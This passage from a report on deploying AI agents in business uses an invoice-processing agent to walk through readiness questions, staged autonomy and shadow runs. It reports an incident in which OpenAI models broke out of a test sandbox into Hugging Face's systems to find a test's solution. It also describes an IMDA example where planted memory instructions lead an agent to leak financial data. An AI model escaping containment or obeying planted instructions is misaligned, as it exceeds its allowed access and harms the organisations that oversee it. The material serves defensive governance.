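The evidence that better governance leads to fewer incidents is weaker still. The Five Eyes guidance illustrates its advice with hypothetical scenarios and doesn't compare incident rates. The accounts by Dayos, MSD and PwC in the Singapore framework describe their controls but give no incident counts from before and after. Experiments do support some individual controls. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, better approval screens more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved. But a company could adopt a whole framework without improving its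 screens, so this result doesn't show that adopting a framework reduces incidents.

Counting incidents can make good governance look harmful. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and notices four. After it introduces better logs and limits, it has 10 incidents a year and notices eight. Recorded incidents have doubled even though actual incidents have halved.

Comparisons between companies can also mislead, because some organisations strengthen their governance in response to a serious incident, and large ones may have both more policies and more agents. A survey could therefore find more incidents among the better-governed companies even if their policies reduced incidents.

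The invoice company could avoid the reporting problem by checking payments at random. But with 20 checks a month, or 240 a year, it would find only about one error a year if the agent mishandled one invoice in 200. The company would notice if the agent became much worse, but it couldn't tell whether a new policy had halved the error rate. A large organisation with many similar teams could learn more by introducing the new policy in randomly chosen teams first and checking the same number of payments in every team.

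## Readiness questions and the decision to release

The finance director has to decide whether the invoice agent may go into production and work on real invoices. Different teams have scored the risks, set the permissions, run the tests and written the incident plan. Each may rely on something that another team knows to be weak, so somebody needs to read all their answers together. For example, the security team may be comfortable because a clerk releases every payment, while the clerk knows that 17 hours a month for 2,000 payments allows only 30 seconds each.

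### Twelve questions before production

For each question, the company decides in advance who answers, what counts as evidence and which answer stops the release. The release also stops if a question goes unanswered.

| Question | Who answers | What counts as evidence | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the task need an agent? | Manager of the process | A count of the cases that a script can't handle | A script would do |
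| 2. What can the agent read? | Owners of the data, with the privacy team | A list of sources, with a reason for each | A source that nobody can justify |
| 3. What is the worst it could do, and can anyone undo it? | Risk team | A worked example with an amount, and a rehearsed reversal | A possible loss above the accepted limit |
| 4. Which limits does software enforce? | Security team | Records of forbidden actions that testers tried and the systems blocked | Only an instruction prevents a serious action |
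| 5. Do reviewers have time to review? | The reviewers | Cases a month, minutes for each, and planted errors caught | Reviewers can't check the facts in the time they have |
| 6. How did the agent do in tests? | Someone who didn't build it | Results for this exact version, against thresholds set beforehand | A missed threshold |
| 7. Who owns the agent, and who accepts the remaining risk? | Senior executive | Two names, and a signature for a specific loss | A vacancy, or a committee with no named member |
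| 8. What can the supplier change? | Purchasing and legal teams | Contract terms on notice, logs and data | The model could change without anyone noticing |
| 9. Who watches the agent? | The team that receives the alerts | A staged fault that reached a person in time | Nobody reads the logs, or the agent can edit them |
| 10. Who can stop it? | Staff on call | A timed drill | Only the builder knows how |
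| 11. Do staff know its typical mistakes? | Line manager | Practice cases in which staff found those mistakes | Attendance records are the only evidence |
| 12. Who does the work if the company withdraws the agent? | Manager of the process | A day's work done without it | Too few people, or nobody who remembers how |

#### The Five Eyes prerequisites

Appendix A of the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lists 18 cyber security prerequisites for organisations that plan to introduce agents. Ten cover design, including strong authentication, a sandboxed environment and keys that expire when the job is finished. The other eight cover development, including checks on third-party components, threat modelling and regular tests of the incident response plan and the people who carry it out.

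One item is that organisations should use only components that their owner "fully understands", including the outside effects they may have. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a literal reading would rule out every agent. A more workable reading is that the owner must know what each component can access and what actions it can trigger. The accounts payable manager can know that the payment tool prepares payments but can't release them, without knowing why the model chose a particular order.

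Appendix A helps most with the questions about permissions, suppliers and shutdown. It doesn't cover whether reviewers have enough time or who takes over the work, because it deals only with security. The main text of the guidance touches on reviewers' time, advising organisations to consider dropping low-value processes before they automate them. For example, if the company returned every invoice that lacked an order number, some of its unusual invoices would never reach an agent or a clerk.

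#### What OpenClaw adds

IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) applies similar questions to a real product. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that started as a hobby project, takes instructions through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 OpenClaw-related vulnerabilities, more than ten of them critical.

Some of OpenClaw's risks come from its default settings. It has the same permissions as the user who installs it, so it can open any file that person can, including stored keys. In a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from anyone present. It also writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so a deployer who checks only that OpenClaw keeps logs could still lose them.

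IMDA recommends that testers attempt forbidden actions, because a network restriction may exist in the settings without taking effect, and that they check what happens when a person refuses the agent's request for approval. If someone asks OpenClaw to clean up a folder, it should list the files it would delete and wait for approval. If the person refuses, the files should still be there. The switch that stops the agent should run on a separate system that the agent can't reach.

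Tests can still miss an attack that builds up over time. In IMDA's example, the agent's memory contains two harmless-looking instructions. One is to gather financial data in one place when preparing reports, and the other is to export any such collection to an external backup. Weeks later, the agent follows both and leaks the data. A tester who starts every test with the agent's memory empty would never see this.

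The advice draws on the experience of organisations that tried OpenClaw, including GovTech, Grab and Microsoft, but IMDA reports no results from their trials.

### Where McKinsey's questions allow an easy yes

*Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, from McKinsey's November issue on risk and resilience (McKinsey, 2025), includes a checklist of nine questions for technology leaders, eight of which call for a yes or no. Some apply before an organisation uses any agents, some before it launches a particular one, and some during deployment.

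The explanations under the questions are more useful than the questions themselves. They suggest, for example, listing each agent's data sources and access rights, and simulating an agent that stops responding. But McKinsey sets no thresholds, doesn't specify what evidence to collect, and doesn't identify any answer that should stop a launch. The invoice company could truthfully say yes to these four questions with very little behind it:

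| McKinsey's question, in short | An easy yes | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI policy address agents? | Someone added a paragraph last month | Name a proposal that the policy changed or stopped |
| Can the organisation control who uses agents? | Every user has a password | Log in with a restricted account and ask for a contract |
| Can it trace what agents do? | The system keeps logs | Reconstruct one of last month's payments within an hour |
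| Is there a contingency plan? | There is a document | Switch the agent off on a busy day and time the recovery |

The question about contingency plans comes in the last phase, when pilots are already running, although McKinsey tells organisations to make these plans before deployment. None of the nine questions covers whether the task needs an agent or how the agent performed in tests. The list may be a reasonable start for executives who oversee dozens of projects, but it's a weak basis for releasing any one agent.

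### The decision on the invoice agent

In the original plan, the agent would handle all 2,000 invoices a month, search the contract archive and email suppliers, and a clerk would release the payments. The alternative is an agent that handles only partial deliveries and credit notes from existing suppliers, about 180 invoices a month, and has no email tool.

| Question | Original plan | Narrower agent |
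|---|---|---|
| 1. Need | **Stop.** A script can handle the 1,700 invoices that need no judgement | All 180 invoices need judgement |
| 2. Data | **Stop.** The agent can search every contract | It reads one invoice, its order and the delivery record; a tool reports only whether the price matches the contract |
| 3. Worst action | A large overpayment, if the manager misses it | An overpayment of up to £10,000, which the finance director accepts |
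| 4. Limits | The database blocks changes to bank details | The same, and the payment tool rejects anything over £10,000 |
| 5. Review | **Stop.** The clerk has 30 seconds for each payment | Five minutes each, or 15 of the clerk's 17 hours |
| 6. Tests | **Stop.** 300 clean runs included only about 45 difficult invoices | Needs 300 clean runs on partial deliveries and credit notes |
| 7. Owner | Accounts payable manager; the finance director accepts the risk | The same |
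| 8. Supplier | The model's vendor gives 30 days' notice of changes | The same |
| 9. Monitoring | Nobody has tested the alerts | Staged fault required before the first live draft |
| 10. Shutdown | Staff can cancel the key, but haven't practised | Drill required before the first live draft |
| 11. Training | The clerk hasn't practised on planted errors | Practice required before the first live draft |
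| 12. Fallback | **Stop.** The company would need two more full-time clerks | About 90 minutes of work a day, half of which the clerk already spends on review |

The company should reject the original plan and narrow the agent's scope. Most of the five stops have little to do with the model's quality, since a more accurate model would not give the clerk more time or supply two spare clerks.

The narrower agent also saves less. The clerk would need 30 hours a month to process the 180 invoices by hand and needs 15 to review the agent's drafts, so the agent saves 180 hours a year. A full round of tests takes about 48 hours of staff time, so monthly rounds would take far more time than the agent saves. With two rounds a year, the company would save about 84 hours but would still have to pay the vendor. The finance director should refuse the project unless the company can automate most of the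 tests or expects to give the agent more authority later.

Other organisations also give agents less authority than they could use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent on a data platform that could run whole workflows by itself. The organisation still required a supervisor to approve consequential actions, such as reloading past data, because a bad reload can corrupt systems that depend on the data. The paper also calls these actions reversible, which is true only if somebody notices the error before the bad data spreads.

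*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) sorts possible uses of agents in small and medium-sized companies into four groups. It recommends piloting an agent that reports on unusual invoices and avoiding one that makes payments autonomously. The narrower invoice agent falls between these two because it prepares payments but can't release them.

### From a shadow run to wider authority

The narrower agent starts with a shadow run, in which it processes real invoices but nobody uses its output. It then moves through three further stages. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends evidence for such steps, including agreement with people's decisions, incidents and how often the agent declines to answer, but leaves the thresholds to each field. The company might choose these:

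| Stage | What the agent may do | Step up when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Process copies of invoices; the clerk doesn't see the results | 300 invoices produce no wrong payment, and the agent gives up on fewer than one in four | It attempts a forbidden action; the run stops |
| Drafts only | Prepare payments for the clerk to release | After four months, at most one draft in 200 is wrong, and the clerk has caught 16 of 20 planted errors | A wrong payment leaves the company, or the clerk runs out of time |
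| Small reversible actions | Put an invoice on hold, record a match, or ask the warehouse to confirm a delivery | Staff have had to undo no more than five of 500 actions | Staff undo more than 1% of actions two months in a row |
| Wider authority | Release payments under £500 after a two-day hold | No further step | Someone finds a wrong payment that the hold didn't stop |

#### What a shadow run can find

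*The Integrator Advantage* calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a first project, partly because it reveals corrections that employees make without recording them. If a supplier bills by the pallet but the company orders by the box, a clerk may have been converting the quantities for years without telling anyone. An agent that didn't know this would report a discrepancy on every invoice from that supplier.

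The clerk has to process the same invoices without seeing the agent's answers. A second person should settle any disagreement, since the clerk may be wrong. At 180 invoices a month, processing 300 would take just under two months.

A shadow run can't test everything. If the agent asks the warehouse about a missing box, nobody answers, so the company doesn't learn what the agent would do next. Because the agent reads real data, the company must settle data access and permissions before the run begins. Software has to enforce the rule that nobody uses the output, for example by giving the agent a key that can't write to any live system.

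During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. They were looking for the test's solution, and their usual safeguards had been deliberately turned off. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising organisations to increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

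#### Evidence for each step up

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets out four levels, at which an agent first only observes, then recommends, then acts and notifies people, and finally works independently within its field. It must spend at least two weeks at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third. Before it may act, people must have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations, it must have had no critical incidents, and the technical owner, the business owner and the security team must all approve.

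The 95% figure is hard to interpret because the framework calls it an acceptance rate in one place and accuracy in another. The two can differ, since a clerk who approves everything unread gives even a bad agent a 100% acceptance rate. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign that reviewers are doing this. A figure that supports promoting the agent under this framework could therefore be a reason to audit the clerk under IMDA's.

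Planted errors test the clerk and improve the estimate of the agent's real error rate. If the clerk catches 16 of 20 planted errors and finds three real ones in 720 drafts, the agent probably made about four. Four errors would exceed the company's limit of one in 200 drafts, although three would not, so the agent should stay limited to drafting for longer.

The minimum periods are also too short to show that serious failures are rare, since the agent would process only about 330 invoices in eight weeks.

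An agent may be ready for more authority in one task but not in another. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes granting autonomy skill by skill, with evidence and a recorded human authorisation for each increase. The invoice agent might be allowed to put partial deliveries on hold by itself while it can still only draft credit notes.

A deployer can also widen the group of users in stages. After GovTech's own staff had used its coding agents, the agency planned to extend them to developers elsewhere in government, and then to outside vendors and contractors.

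Most organisations should probably stay in the early stages for now. *CAGE-1* (2026) recommends that most enterprises begin with agents that only retrieve information or prepare actions for approval, and that high-risk agents pass a formal evaluation before they act on their own. Sources disagree about whether the invoice agent should ever reach the last stage. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance considers automatic customer refunds suitable for its third level if they stay within limits. The company can wait to decide until it has results from the third stage.

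### Stepping back and withdrawing the agent

Reducing an agent's authority should be easier than increasing it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions, but lets any team member demote the system without formal approval. One critical error, an error rate above the threshold for two cycles in a row, or a shortage of people to check the output is enough to justify a demotion.

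A shortage of reviewers is easy to overlook because the agent's results may look fine. If the clerk goes on leave for two weeks and nobody else has practised the reviews, the agent should return to its shadow run.

Software can make some of these changes automatically. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents that repair large computer networks, uses the number of automatic reversals as one measure of whether an agent should have more authority. If failures rise sharply across the whole system, the agents return to only giving advice. The company's payment system could similarly withdraw the invoice agent's permission to release payments as soon as staff cancel two of its payments in one day.

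If an attacker has compromised the agent, the company needs to do more than move it back a stage. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* recommends rebuilding the agent's environment from a known good version instead of just restarting it, and extending the recovery to its memory and connected services where relevant. The invoice agent keeps no memory between invoices, but the company would still have to check every match and every hold the agent had recorded since the attack.

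### Checklists as a formality

Project teams soon learn which answers get an agent approved, and may give those answers even when they are untrue. SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* describes organisations that know a lot about AI governance but don't enforce it consistently. This is a trade publication's observation, and there is little direct research on readiness checklists for agents.

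Surgery offers better evidence on whether checklists work. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*). When Ontario's hospitals adopted such checklists more widely, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 hospitals (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). Staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, or the first study, which had no separate control group, may have overestimated the benefit. In either case, an organisation can't assume that a checklist works just because people fill it in.

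The company can discourage empty answers by asking for a record, such as the log of a blocked action, instead of accepting a yes. It can also count how often the questions change a decision. If ten agents in a row pass all twelve questions without changes, either the proposals were unusually good or the reviewers did not read the answers closely.

### The cost of delay

Slow approval also has disadvantages. Dayos saves $121,000 a year with its helpdesk agent, so each month of delay would have cost it about $10,000. Cyber Sierra told IMDA that its agent cut the time needed for a security questionnaire from typically more than 100 hours of manual work to 15 minutes, though it didn't say how long people then spent checking the answers. Delay can be a security problem too, since the Australian Signals Directorate expects agents to become a powerful aid to cyber defenders.

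Excessive caution seems to be less common than hasty deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, who helped lead OWASP's report on the subject, as saying that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. Fogel works for an AI security company, which has an interest in that message. The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* suggests that organisations can adopt agents while limiting their autonomy. It reports that agents are rapidly moving beyond pilot projects, although none of the organisations interviewed reported giving them unrestricted autonomy.

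For the invoice agent, a two-month shadow run delays saving 30 hours of the clerk's time. At £20 an hour, that is £600, which is less than the company would lose by paying a single false invoice for £900. A company in Cyber Sierra's position would gain much more from a shorter shadow run. It could also move to drafts sooner, because a person can check a questionnaire before anyone outside the company sees it.
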